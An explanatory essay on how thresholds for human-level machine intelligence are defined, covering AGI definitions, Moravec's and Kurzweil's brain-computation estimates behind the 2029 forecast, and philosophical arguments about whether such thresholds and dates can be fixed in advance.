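# Thresholds for human-level machine intelligence, and whether they can be fixed in advance

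## What is a threshold for human-level machine intelligence?

Human-level machine intelligence is the ability of a machine to equal a person across a stated range of tasks. Researchers have pursued it since the middle of the twentieth century, and forecasters have tried to predict when they will succeed. Most people now call the goal artificial general intelligence (AGI), though the field has never agreed on a definition of that term. A threshold is a stated condition, and human-level machine intelligence counts as having arrived once a machine meets it. The condition might be a computing speed, an exam pass mark or a share of the jobs people are paid to do.

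A forecast of human-level machine intelligence needs a threshold because, without one, nobody can check whether it was reached by the predicted date. In 1967 Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, predicted that "within a generation" the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2023), in *How do we know how smart AI systems are?*, takes a generation to be about thirty years and judges Minsky clearly overoptimistic. This is easy to judge only because the machines of 1997 were so far from anything he could have meant. Had they come closer, people could have argued for years over "substantially". Minsky was more specific in 1970, when he predicted machines that would "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke, have a fight" (quoted in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General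 Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*). An observer could look for these abilities, although the list doesn't specify how well a machine must play office politics.

Without a stated threshold, forecasters can also seem to disagree when they don't. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) give a hypothetical example in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models drafted and the researchers checked. A forecaster predicts AGI by 2030, and an economist predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045. Both may be right, because the forecaster is dating the first system with the ability, which the company that built it may not have released yet, while the economist is dating a change in the labour market.

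### Where the terms come from

The goal is older than either of its usual names. John McCarthy (2004), another founder of the field, traced it to Alan Turing in 1947 and recalled that all the early workers "took human level as the goal". By his account, people began to treat AI as a technology for industry, with narrower aims, only in the 1970s. McCarthy complained in *From Where AI Is Now to Human-Level AI* that slow progress had led many people to redefine AI, sometimes by leaving to humans parts of the task that a human-level program should do itself. He called the original aim "human-level AI".

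"AGI" grew out of a similar discontent. Mitchell told Scientific American that the term appealed to researchers who thought that successes at single tasks, such as IBM's Deep Blue beating the chess champion Garry Kasparov, had drawn the field away from its purpose. The earliest known use is in a 1997 paper on the military dangers of new technology, *Nanotechnology and International Security*, by the Maryland researcher Mark Gubrud, but the term spread by another route. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin needed a title for a book on broadly capable AI, and that Shane Legg, a researcher who had worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". At the time of the book, Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose forecast for 2029 is among the best known, was using "strong AI" for much the same thing. Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper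 only later.

"General" describes the range of tasks a machine can handle, while "human-level" describes how well it performs them. In his September 2026 article *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, George Musser illustrates the difference by noting that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were barely articulate but general. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who cares mainly about breadth, therefore dates AGI to those early models. Other researchers in the article deny that the systems of 2026 qualify, even as OpenAI suggests that AGI has arrived or is close. A threshold has to specify both breadth and level of performance, and neither has a natural boundary. Goertzel points out that no real intelligence is totally general, and he told Musser that "the human level is an arbitrary point". Gubrud had already guessed in 1997 that AI systems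 would develop in unexpected forms, "bypassing human equivalence".

### Computing, performance and signs of progress

A computing threshold is an amount of computing that somebody holds to be enough for human-level intelligence, usually on the strength of an estimate of what the human brain does. A performance threshold is a statement of what a machine can do, whatever its parts and methods. Gubrud's definition of AGI combined the two. He meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", which is roughly a computing condition, and that people could use in nearly any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind, which is a performance condition. A machine could easily satisfy one half without the other. A very fast computer with no good program meets only the computing half, and a slower one with excellent methods might meet only the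 performance half. (Kurzweil's forecast also drew on both kinds, with an estimate of the brain's speed and a test by conversation.)

Computing thresholds are attractive because computing is comparatively easy to count and its growth has followed trends that a forecaster can extend. Their weakness is that they rely on computing to indicate ability. Sarma and colleagues discuss definitions of AGI based on the computing used to train a system, and treat them as a rough aid to policy because "input levels do not uniquely determine capability".

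Many famous achievements in AI were signs of progress, not thresholds of either kind. A sign of progress makes human-level intelligence look nearer, but few people would accept it as the arrival of human-level intelligence. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) treats Deep Blue this way, and also Watson, the IBM system that beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Watson wrongly answered a question about Chicago's airports that any frequent flier in the United States could have answered, and moving its technology to insurance or call centres would have required significant reprogramming.

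An event is a threshold, and not just a sign, when someone has committed in advance to what it would show. Someone who announces before a chess match with Kasparov that a winning machine will count as intelligent has set a threshold, perhaps a bad one. Saying only that a win would be impressive does not set one, however hard Kasparov is to beat. One can check whether a forecast sets a threshold by asking what the forecaster would conclude if the event happened and nothing else did.

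### What a performance threshold must settle

The phrase "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves at least three choices unstated, according to Aguilera Briones (2026) in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*: which humans, which tasks, and under what conditions of access and effort. A full definition would specify which people and tasks are meant, how reliably the machine must perform, at what cost, with which tools, and who judges.

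Suppose a machine attempts 100 tasks, beats the median adult (the one with as many adults above as below) on 90 of them, and fails the other 10. It passes the rule "a machine is human-level if it beats the median adult on most of the tasks". The table changes one part of that rule at a time. All the numbers here are invented.

| Choice | Change to the rule | Tasks the machine wins | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
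| People | Compare it with a specialist in each task | 35 of 100 | Not human-level |
| Tasks | Require all the tasks | 90 of 100 | Not human-level |
| Tasks | Require all, but drop physical tasks (the ten failures) | 90 of 90 | Human-level |
| Reliability | Count its typical attempt instead of its best of ten | 45 of 100 | Not human-level |
| Cost | Count only wins that cost less than a person's wage | 40 of 100 | Not human-level |
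| Tools | Give the adults a calculator and a search engine | 48 of 100 | Not human-level |
| Judge | Let an outsider draw up a new list of 100 tasks | 47 of 100 | Not human-level |

Published definitions of human-level machine intelligence differ in several ways, including the human baseline, or the people a machine is compared with. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, uses a well-educated individual as its baseline and rejects a "superhuman aggregate" of everything that all such individuals know. Another definition, listed by Sarma and colleagues, requires a system to match the best professionals at virtually every cognitive task. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that people vary so much in education, culture and access to tools that "human-level" has no well-defined reference point and is only a "sociological comparison". That may make the term unusable in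 a mathematical theory of intelligence, but a forecaster needs only a named group of people who can be tested.

The range of tasks matters as much. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) compares three companies' definitions. Microsoft describes AGI as the point at which AI can match people at all tasks, OpenAI as AI that outperforms people at "most economically valuable work", and Google as AI that is at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks. The invented machine fails Microsoft's definition. It meets Google's if the list is a fair sample of cognitive tasks, and whether it meets OpenAI's depends on whether the ten failures include the work that people pay most for.

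Requiring a machine to beat the median adult on "all tasks" also sets a standard that nearly every human would fail. By the definition of a median, adults on average fall below it on about half of the 100 tasks.

There is a long-running dispute over whether the threshold should include physical tasks. One old proposal, the coffee test, requires a machine to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. Mitchell writes in Scientific American that common definitions dropped physical tasks once it became obvious that machines would go on struggling to handle objects, and that AGI came to mean the ability to do what a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. *A Definition of AGI* deliberately excludes motor skills, treating them as a matter of "actuators or sensors" rather than of mind. That choice is defensible, but it removes tasks at which machines were known to be weak.

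Definitions often don't specify how reliable a machine must be, although reliability can change whether a machine meets them. A machine could do better than people at every step of a job and still do worse at the job as a whole. If it gets each step right 95% of the time, its errors are independent and nobody corrects them, it will complete a twenty-step job about 36% of the time (0.95^20 ≈ 0.36).

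Surveys of AI researchers have used a demanding threshold, which Aguilera Briones gives as unaided machines accomplishing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The word "unaided" rules out the arrangement McCarthy complained of, in which people quietly do the hard part. The threshold also has to specify what tools the people in the comparison may use and how long they get. In the extreme case described in *From AGI to ASI* (2026), people with unlimited time and tools could match artificial superintelligence at any task by first inventing it and then using it.

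The remaining element is the judge. For any definition, Aguilera Briones proposes asking who wrote it, who gains from the verdict, who certifies it, who can check or appeal it, and who may revise the rule. He compares a company that defines its own success to a firm that writes the safety standard for its own products. The company's test results may be true, but the worry is that it also picked the tasks.

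### Three senses of "fixed in advance"

Suppose somebody makes all these choices, writes down the 100 tasks and seals the list in an envelope. The threshold then has settled wording, because the condition is written in advance and nobody can change it later. It may still lack a lasting meaning, because by the time a machine meets the condition, doing so may no longer show what the writer wanted it to show. It may also lack a predictable date, because writing down a condition does not tell anyone when a machine will meet it.

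A machine can easily meet the wording of a threshold without meeting its intended meaning. If engineers train it on close copies of the 100 tasks, it may pass them all and still be unable to do a 101st. Exams written for people carry the same risk. Ernest Davis, writing for the OECD, an intergovernmental body, notes that the designers of such exams assume test takers share the basic features of human intelligence. A bar exam, for instance, can leave out most of the abilities a lawyer needs because a person who passes usually has them, but a machine that passes might not.

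Procedural rules are better at protecting a threshold's wording than its meaning. Aguilera Briones wants people who set thresholds to state them beforehand, record any changes and never apply a revision to results already known. These rules prevent cheating after the event, but they can't ensure that passing a threshold will be as significant as those people expected. Precise wording can even leave out part of the intended meaning. Sarma and colleagues observe that a forecasting platform can't cleanly settle "reaching AGI", so platforms write resolution criteria, concrete rules for deciding the question, which cover less than most people mean by AGI. A computing threshold is an extreme case. It is worded as a number, and the date it will be reached may be fairly easy to predict from hardware trends, so nearly all the doubt is about whether reaching that number means human-level intelligence.

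The objection to setting thresholds early is that nobody can say how much computing, or which feat, will amount to human-level intelligence until they know what kind of technology will produce it. A forecast date based on such a threshold therefore depends on a guess about a machine that nobody yet knows how to build.

This objection applies to lasting meaning and, through it, to the predicted date of human-level intelligence. It doesn't apply to settled wording, because anyone can write down a number or a list of tasks without knowing anything about the technology. Adams and colleagues accepted a mild form of the objection in 2012, when they drew up requirements for human-level AGI. They warned readers not to treat the requirements as final, because they expected their understanding of what AGI requires to change as research went on.

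## What threshold did Kurzweil set, and how did he reach 2029?

Kurzweil forecasts that machines will reach human-level intelligence by 2029. He estimates how many calculations a brain performs each second, works out when a computer that fast will be cheap, and allows about ten more years for the software. The roboticist Hans Moravec had already made a similar forecast, using a different way of measuring the brain. His version is the better place to begin because readers can check each step.

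### Moravec's retina

While working on robot vision in the early 1970s, Moravec found his laboratory's computer far too slow for even simple stereo vision. His adviser, McCarthy, thought existing computers were fast enough for human-level AI and that only theoretical breakthroughs were missing, which he jokingly put at "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". Moravec (2004) recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that he made a first estimate by comparing switching operations in the brain with switching in computer circuits, and got about a trillion operations per second (10^12). The computers available to AI researchers then performed about a million.

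In the 1980s he turned to a better method, and *Brains, Eyes and Computers* (Moravec, 1998) sets out a later version of it. The method starts with the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because neuroscientists understand it unusually well and programmers have written software that does a similar job.

1. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, and each reports an edge or a movement in one patch of the image.
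2. The retina processes about ten images per second, which makes 10 million detections per second.
3. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for one detection, so matching the retina takes about a billion instructions per second (10^9).
4. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes about 100 trillion instructions per second (10^14).

Step 3 supplies a conversion factor, the amount of computing a machine needs for each unit of the brain's work. Moravec took it from working programs, which is a strength, but those programs only detect edges and motion. Step 4 assumes that the rest of the brain converts at the same rate, and its result depends heavily on how one measures size. Moravec gives the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion. Scaling by neurons would therefore multiply the retina's figure by 1,000 instead of 100,000,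 giving one trillion for the brain instead of 100 trillion. His 1988 book did scale by neuron count and arrived at 10 trillion, presumably from somewhat different inputs. He later switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina.

Moravec (1998) also checks his brain estimate against chess in *Power and Presence*. When Deep Blue reached world-champion level, its specialised chips were doing the work of a computer running about 3 trillion instructions per second, or 1/30 of his figure for the brain. He argues that this supports the estimate, because Kasparov could plausibly apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of 1/30. But nobody has measured that efficiency. If the brain estimate had been ten times higher, the match would have implied an efficiency of 1/300, which sounds about as plausible.

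Moravec's figure is for running very efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together, not for simulating a brain. It allows each neuron 1,000 instructions per second, which he says is probably too few to simulate one. Nobody had written the efficient programs he had in mind for most of the brain, so even this hardware estimate includes a guess about software.

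### Did *Mind Children* predict 2010 or 2028?

Later writers disagree about what Moravec predicted in *Mind Children* (1988). Some read it as a forecast of human-level AI in about 2010, which would make it clearly wrong, and others read it as giving 2028. Moravec thought a humanlike machine needed 10 trillion operations per second. He projected that if prices kept falling at the same rate, a $10 million supercomputer would reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. He also wrote of human equivalence in 40 years, which would be 2028 if counted from the book's publication.

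Moravec's own accounts favour the later date. *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface* (1998) states that *Mind Children* put humanlike performance in $10,000 personal computers forty years ahead, or about 2028. The 2010 date was for a machine with enough computing power, and by 1998 Moravec was explaining that nobody would use such a machine for AI, because it made no sense to tie up a $20 million computer to imitate one person when real people were plentiful. AI research would therefore have to wait for lower prices.

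The supercomputers arrived early. Moravec notes that several had passed 10 trillion operations per second by the early 2000s, and that in 2004 Virginia Tech did it by linking 1,100 Macintosh computers for about six million dollars. Anyone who treated his 1988 figure alone as the threshold would have had to declare then that machines had reached human-level intelligence. Moravec also separated hardware from ability in his later forecasts. In his 1998 paper *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, he expected the necessary hardware in cheap machines in the 2020s, but in his book of the same year he projected humanlike competence in $1,000 computers in forty years, or about 2038.

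### Kurzweil's count of connections

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil estimated the brain's speed by counting its parts:

- 100 billion neurons × 1,000 connections each = 100 trillion connections
- 100 trillion connections × 200 calculations per second = 20 million billion calculations per second (2 × 10^16)

Kurzweil's figure is 200 times Moravec's. Moravec asked what a piece of nerve tissue accomplishes and how little computation a program would need to do the same. Kurzweil assumed that every connection calculates all the time, which gives each neuron 200,000 calculations per second, and he made no allowance for programs that could get the same result with fewer. His most doubtful input is the unquantified assumption that a signal crossing a connection is equivalent to one calculation. It might be equivalent to a hundred, or a hundredth, and a more accurate count of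 neurons would not help to decide.

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil rounded the figure to 10^16. He repeated it in *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (Spicer, 2009), recorded for the Computer History Museum, and called it the most conservative estimate of what simulating a whole brain would take. A conservative estimate here is a high one, because a higher figure puts the date later. *How to Create a Mind* (2012) reportedly lowers the figure to 10^14, the figure Moravec had settled on.

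| Estimate | Method | Operations per second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moravec, 1970s | Switching operations in the brain | 10^12 |
| Moravec, 1988 | Retina, scaled by neuron count | 10^13 |
| Moravec, 1998 | Retina, scaled by volume | 10^14 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | Every connection, 200 times per second | 2 × 10^16 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 and 2009 | Rounded estimate | 10^16 |
| Kurzweil, 2012 | As reported | 10^14 |

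Kurzweil's books put the threshold at 10^14 calculations per second or higher, not at the trillion (10^12) that some press accounts report. The figure he published in 1999 is 20,000 times the press figure. A trillion would also have been a strange choice, because by Moravec's account the fastest supercomputers had already reached a trillion operations per second in 1998. Moravec is the only forecaster in the table who used that number, in the 1970s.

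### The falling price of computing

Kurzweil turns a computing speed into a date by extrapolating how much computing a dollar buys. His law of accelerating returns holds that information technologies get exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next one easier to design. He regards Moore's law, the observation that chip makers keep fitting more transistors on a chip, as only the latest stretch of a longer trend. He told Spicer that the trend had run through electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Transistors took over when engineers could shrink vacuum tubes no further, and he expected another technology to replace flat chips in the same way.

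Kurzweil has given different speeds for this trend. In a 1995 talk, published as *Turing's Prophecy* (Kurzweil, 2001), he said that the computing available at a given price had doubled every 18 months since the American census of 1890. By 2009 he was saying that it doubled in less than a year, and that a dollar bought a trillion times as much computing as it had a century earlier. A trillionfold gain in a century is about 40 doublings, or one about every two and a half years, whereas doubling every 18 months would have produced more than 60. The statements are consistent only if the doubling had been getting faster. Data that Moravec collected on 150 computers did show this, with the doubling time falling from two years in the 1950s to 1970s to one year in the late 1990s.

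The acceleration did not last. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil gives a doubling time of about sixteen months and reports that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005. Those two numbers agree, since 11,200 times is about 13.5 doublings, which would take about 18 years at that rate, and the book covers a span of about 18 years. Computing per dollar still grew exponentially, but doubling every year would have multiplied it by about 260,000, or about 23 times as much.

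*Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’* argues that Kurzweil seems to have picked examples that fit his law, since many technologies have violated it. This is a fair criticism of a general law of technology, but it matters less for the 2029 forecast, which needs only the price of computing to keep falling.

### What an error in the brain estimate costs

Estimates of the brain's computing power range from 10^12 to 2 × 10^16, but Kurzweil argues that even a large error would shift his predicted date only modestly, because computing power grows exponentially. If the true requirement is E times his estimate and the computing a dollar buys doubles every T years, the date moves back by T × log₂(E) years. If the requirement is 100 times his estimate, the hardware arrives about 6.6 doublings late, which is less than seven years at one doubling a year.

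| Brain needs more computing by a factor of | Doublings | Delay at 12 months each | Delay at 16 months each | Delay at 24 months each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 3.3 | 3.3 years | 4.4 years | 6.6 years |
| 100 | 6.6 | 6.6 years | 8.9 years | 13.3 years |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 10.0 years | 13.3 years | 19.9 years |
| 1,000,000 | 19.9 | 19.9 years | 26.6 years | 39.9 years |

Moravec had made the same argument in *Mind Children*, estimating that a thousandfold error would shift the arrival of intelligent machines by only 20 years. That matches the two-year doubling in the last column.

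The arithmetic is sound, but it depends on the price trend continuing for as long as the error requires. Dettmers (2015) estimated the brain's computing power by comparing its information processing step by step with deep learning, and used the estimate to argue that a technological singularity this century is unlikely. A higher estimate could hardly support that conclusion by itself. At one doubling a year, the original estimate would have to be too low by a factor of more than a trillion trillion to move a date from 2019 to beyond 2100. Anyone who expects so long a delay must also doubt that prices will keep falling, and Dettmers did draw on knowledge of high-performance computing as well as of the brain.

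The defence also covers only errors in the amount of computing, so the formula doesn't apply if what is missing is an idea.

### Hardware by 2019, software by 2029

Kurzweil accepts that computing power alone is not enough, and his forecast has two thresholds with different dates. The first is for computing power. He told Spicer that $1,000 would buy 10^16 calculations per second by 2019, and described this as "pretty non-controversial". He said the more interesting issue was whether the software would exist, and elsewhere he has called software "the gating item". *The Singularity Is Near* covers the two problems in consecutive chapters, one on achieving the brain's computational capacity and one on achieving the software of human intelligence.

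Kurzweil expected the software to come from reverse-engineering the brain: working out its methods from scans and models and reproducing them in a computer. In 2009 he said that the resolution of brain scanning was doubling every year, that the amount of data was doubling too, and that researchers had already modelled about 20 regions of the brain. He concluded that by 2029 scientists would understand the brain well enough to recreate its algorithms. He later told O'Keefe (2013), in *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?*, that he had "consistently said 2029" and that hardware and software were both progressing exponentially.

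Kurzweil's argument is stronger for hardware than for software. His hardware date comes from a growth trend and a target number. His software forecast relies on the improving quality of brain scans, but Kurzweil did not say in the 2009 interview how good a scan must be to yield the algorithms. Without that level, a yearly doubling in quality can't be converted into a date. The choice of 2029 is therefore a judgement about how fast neuroscience would advance, and Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, criticised this step.

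The ten-year gap also makes the brain estimate much less important than it looks. If $1,000 buys one brain's worth of calculations in 2019 and the amount doubles yearly, it buys about a thousand brains' worth in 2029. Kurzweil's figure could therefore be a thousand times too low without delaying the date he forecast. Whether the brain performs 10^14 or 10^16 calculations per second hardly affects that date, as long as the hardware arrives on his schedule.

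Kurzweil's performance threshold for human-level intelligence is the Turing test, in which a machine converses by text and judges try to tell it from a person. In his 1995 talk he said that passing the test signifies human-level intelligence but that failing it doesn't prove the lack of it, since a dolphin would fail. His bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor depends on a strict version of the test.

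### What $1,000 bought in 2019

The date for the hardware prediction has passed, and the prediction failed on its own terms. In 2019 about $1,000 to $1,200 bought Nvidia's GeForce RTX 2080 Ti, a graphics card with a peak of about 13 trillion standard calculations per second (1.3 × 10^13), nearly 800 times short of 10^16. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* allowed a higher price of $4,000 in 1999 dollars, which in 2019 would have bought Nvidia's $2,500 Titan RTX and a computer to put it in. Even if one counts the low-precision arithmetic that neural networks use, the Titan RTX reached about 130 trillion calculations per second, about 150 times short of the book's 2 × 10^16.

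The graphics card's 130 trillion does, however, exceed the figure reported from 2012, which was 10^14. Kurzweil lowered the estimate years before 2019, so he can't have done it to rescue a prediction that had already failed. Even so, his readers could judge the same card a clear miss or a success depending on which of his books they used.

By the reasoning in his defence, an 800-fold shortfall is 9.6 doublings, or nearly 13 years at sixteen months each. That moves the hardware date to about 2032, after the software was supposed to be ready. The Titan's more favourable numbers move it to about 2029, which leaves no margin between the hardware and software dates.

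AI companies spent billions of dollars filling data centres with these chips rather than waiting for a $1,000 machine. Moravec had proposed spending on that scale in a 1978 magazine article, but by 1998 he was calling the idea implausible.

Kurzweil's predictions about the form of the hardware were less accurate than his predictions about its price. In the 1995 talk, he anticipated superconducting circuits, which give off no heat, and said that improvements in the late 1990s would let engineers build chips as cubes with many layers. He expected thousand-layer cubes to supply ten doublings of performance over three decades. Ordinary silicon supplied most of the gains instead. This fits his view that the trend matters more than the technology behind it, but it also means that he extended the trend correctly for years while being wrong about what would sustain it.

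### The forecast in 2024, and the date of 2045

*The Singularity is Nearer* repeats the 2029 date and defines it by the Turing test. Kurzweil writes that a machine that passes a valid test has mastered language and commonsense reasoning as people have. He expects such a machine to be far better than the best humans in most fields, and to have to hide this to pass. On that view, machines would reach human level in most individual subjects before 2029.

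Kurzweil kept the same date but changed an important part of his reasoning, his account of where the software comes from. In the early chapters, he puts less weight on scanning brains than he did in 2009, and more on neural networks, programs loosely modelled on the brain that learn from examples. He says the basic idea was available in the 1960s, but computing wasn't cheap enough for large networks until the mid-2010s. If so, cheaper computing did much of what he had expected neuroscience to do.

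Other forecasters have moved towards Kurzweil's date of 2029. He cites a 2018 survey in which AI experts expected human-level machine intelligence in about 2060. By May 2022 the consensus on the forecasting website Metaculus matched his, and it later moved to as early as 2026. His date no longer looks eccentric, though agreement among forecasters can't confirm it. He also thinks people discount each achievement once a machine has managed it. His example is Tomaso Poggio, an AI expert at MIT. In October 2014 Poggio said that describing the content of an image would be among the hardest things for a machine to do, and he thought it was at least twenty years away. The next month Google showed a system that could do it, and Poggio then questioned whether the ability amounted to real intelligence.

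Kurzweil's date of 2045 is for a different event, the Singularity, when people merge with AI and multiply their intelligence millions of times. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs the argument from the 2005 book. On this argument, $1,000 will buy about 10^17 calculations per second in the early 2030s, and the world will spend about $10^12 a year on computing. Together these give 10^26 calculations per second of new capacity each year, roughly what ten billion human brains perform at 10^16 each. The price assumption is cautious, because Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 10^16 as early as 2019. But this total is only an estimate of how much machine computing there will be. To date the Singularity, he also had to decide how much computing would transform human society, and AI Impacts describes that part of the argument as a guess.

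## Why might a threshold require knowing the technology first?

People who object to setting thresholds in advance give three separate reasons. First, a machine's computing needs depend on its program, so nobody can calculate them for a program that doesn't exist. Second, inventions are new knowledge, and the philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict knowledge before having it. Third, human-level machine intelligence may need ideas that nobody has had yet, and these could take any length of time to find. Critics often treat these as a single objection, although one may apply to a forecast when another doesn't.

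### The conversion factor

Every forecast based on the brain's speed uses some version of this formula:

computing a machine needs = computing the brain does × conversion factor

Neuroscientists can improve the estimate of the brain's computing speed, but not the conversion factor, which depends on the machine's algorithms, the step-by-step methods its program follows. Suppose scientists knew for certain that a brain performs 10^15 calculations per second. A program that tracked the chemistry of every neuron might need 1,000 times as many, or 10^18, while a program with clever shortcuts might need a thousandth as many, or 10^12. In this invented example, the threshold could be uncertain by a factor of a million even with a perfect measurement of the brain.

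Moravec took his factor from robot vision programs, and Kurzweil in effect chose a factor of one by counting each signal between neurons as one calculation. McCarthy thought the true factor might be tiny. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), he gave his opinion that computers had been fast enough 30 years earlier "if only we knew how to program them". He argued that when a computer needs far more computation than a person to do a task equally well, its programmers haven't understood the mechanisms that make the task easy for people. In his example, human chess players split a position into parts, analyse each part and then consider how the parts interact. Chess programs treated the position as a whole, and he thought Deep Blue made up for this with many millions of times as much computation.

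Other figures on Deep Blue roughly support him. The philosopher John Searle, reviewing Kurzweil in The New York Review of Books in 1999, wrote that the machine examined 200 million positions per second and that a good player might calculate a few hundred at most. In three minutes, a plausible time for one move, Deep Blue would examine 36 billion, about 100 million times the human number.

Moravec, by contrast, treated Deep Blue's 3 trillion instructions per second as support for his estimate of the brain's computing power. If a program that played chess as people do needed only a millionth of that speed, 3 million instructions per second would be enough, which is not far above what AI researchers had in the early 1970s. The match against Kasparov doesn't show whether Moravec or McCarthy was right, because nobody has written the program McCarthy had in mind.

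Kurzweil's defence was that errors matter little when growth is exponential, and it works well as long as the error has known limits. Even an enormous range of estimates then translates into a limited number of years. For example, the low estimate could be a million calculations per second, roughly the speed of those 1970s machines, and the high estimate 10^18, the larger of two figures that the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave for the brain's cortex in IEEE Spectrum's *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away* (2017). The high estimate is a trillion times the low one, which is about 40 doublings, or 53 years at sixteen months each.

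A 53-year window is far too wide to defend 2029, but it does have a latest date, which can't be set without a high value. The defence also fails if no suitable program exists. In 1997, no program could hold an unrestricted conversation at any speed, and making Deep Blue a million times faster would only have improved its chess.

### The brain as an upper limit

Defenders of computing thresholds can reply that the brain provides the missing limit. A brain is a physical object that produces human intelligence, so some finite amount of processing must be enough. If a computer can copy that processing in sufficient detail, which researchers call whole brain emulation, the computing needed for the copy is an upper bound. A better program might need far less, but nobody would need more, since they could run the emulation.

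The bound is rough because it depends on how much detail the copy needs. Reproducing the signals between neurons takes much less computing than reproducing the molecules inside them. In *One Half of an Argument*, Kurzweil (2001) expected that many details could be left out. He wrote that a program can do the same job as a cluster of neurons, often with substantially less computing than modelling each neuron would take. He credited this finding to Carver Mead and to Lloyd Watts, who had modelled more than a dozen brain regions involved in hearing.

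The bound doesn't give a date either. An emulation also needs a map of a brain's connections and an understanding of how the parts behave, and faster computers provide neither. The economist Robin Hanson told IEEE Spectrum that computers as capable as the brain would arrive within a century or so if people managed to emulate brains, and in two to four centuries if they didn't. His estimate therefore differed by a century or more depending on which technology succeeded.

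The bound does provide a one-sided threshold. Once computers comfortably exceed it, a lack of computing power can no longer explain the absence of human-level machines. There is no matching lower bound, because nobody has shown that intelligence needs some minimum speed. A good enough program could be written long before hardware reaches any estimate of the brain's speed.

This problem applies only to thresholds defined by computing power. If the threshold is passing a test of 100 tasks, a machine that passes has met it whether it runs at 10^12 or 10^18 calculations per second.

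### Does predicting an invention mean making it?

Popper's argument covers inventions of every kind. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he set out to refute theories, such as Marxism, that claim to predict history by scientific laws. He reasoned that nobody can predict the course of history because it depends strongly on the growth of knowledge, which nobody can predict by scientific methods. He thought the claim about knowledge convincing in itself, and *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes his preface on the point: "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Anyone who could anticipate it would already know it today. Popper accepted that this was not a proof, but said he had proved separately that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods.

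The moral philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre gives an example in chapter 8 of *After Virtue* (1981). Someone in the Stone Age predicts that a person will invent the wheel within ten years. A friend asks what a wheel is, and the forecaster describes the rim, the spokes and the hub. In doing so, the forecaster has invented the wheel, so there is nothing left to predict.

MacIntyre's claim is that radically new concepts can't be predicted, but he thought some other things in human life could be. *After Virtue, 3rd edition*, Dallas Baptist University's outline of his book, lists people's schedules and statistical regularities as examples. He adds that people can sometimes explain an innovation afterwards even though nobody could have predicted it.

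The wheel example does rule out predicting in detail how an invention will work. A complete description of a human-level program would be the program. But the Stone Age forecaster could have made a different prediction, that within ten years one person would be able to move a load that now takes ten people to drag. The friend could check this without hearing a word about hubs. (It would also come true if somebody tamed an ox.)

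Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* notes that people predicted television at the beginning of the twentieth century without understanding how to make a set. Its main criticism of Popper is that if "future knowledge" means knowledge people will have later and lack now, then nobody has it now by definition, and nothing follows about how much of the future people can foresee. Similarly, a professor can't show that students won't know some of the exam answers by saying that nobody can know the answers to questions they don't know the answers to. That is true whether or not the exam contains any such questions. The criticism seems right as a point of logic, though the article grants that unforeseen discoveries will probably go on shaping history.

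People sometimes apply MacIntyre's argument to predictions it doesn't cover. The Acton Institute's *Tempering predictions of progress* uses it against a speech in which Bill Gates predicted important advances in speech recognition, touch screens and tablets that could read handwriting. All three are now ordinary. Gates was describing what computers would do for their users, and cruder versions already existed, so he didn't have to foresee a radically new concept.

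Human-level intelligence is easier to describe in advance than most inventions, because people already have it. A forecaster can point to a person doing a job and ask for a machine that does the same. The argument from invention is stronger for what comes after that, because nobody can point to an example. The roboticist Rodney Brooks told IEEE Spectrum that nobody could sensibly project how human-level machines would change the world. He compared it to reading Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers and trying to predict how computers would change the world over the next 70 or 80 years. His comparison counts against Kurzweil's picture of 2045 much more than against the threshold for 2029.

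Predicted dates are harder to defend than descriptions. Popper wrote that his argument rules out predictions only to the extent that new knowledge may influence the outcome, and that it does not rule out predictions of what will happen under given conditions. One such conditional prediction is "If prices keep halving every year, $1,000 will buy 10^16 calculations per second by 2019." The arrival of human-level software depends heavily on new knowledge, so Popper's argument would rule out predicting its date.

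Even so, his argument shows at most that nobody can deduce the date by scientific methods, and many forecasters claim only a probability. The Adam Smith Institute's *Future Inventions* accepts Popper's point but adds that human motives influence the course of future knowledge. A discovery that thousands of well-funded researchers are trying to make is more likely to be made than one nobody is looking for, though we can't tell from that alone whether it will take ten years or a hundred.

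### When the missing part is an idea

McCarthy doubted predicted dates for a more practical reason. He wrote in 2007 that most AI researchers believed human-level intelligence required new fundamental ideas, and that therefore nobody could predict when it would come. He had said much the same in 1974. On one of his slides, he gave the timing as "Maybe 5 years. Maybe 500 years."

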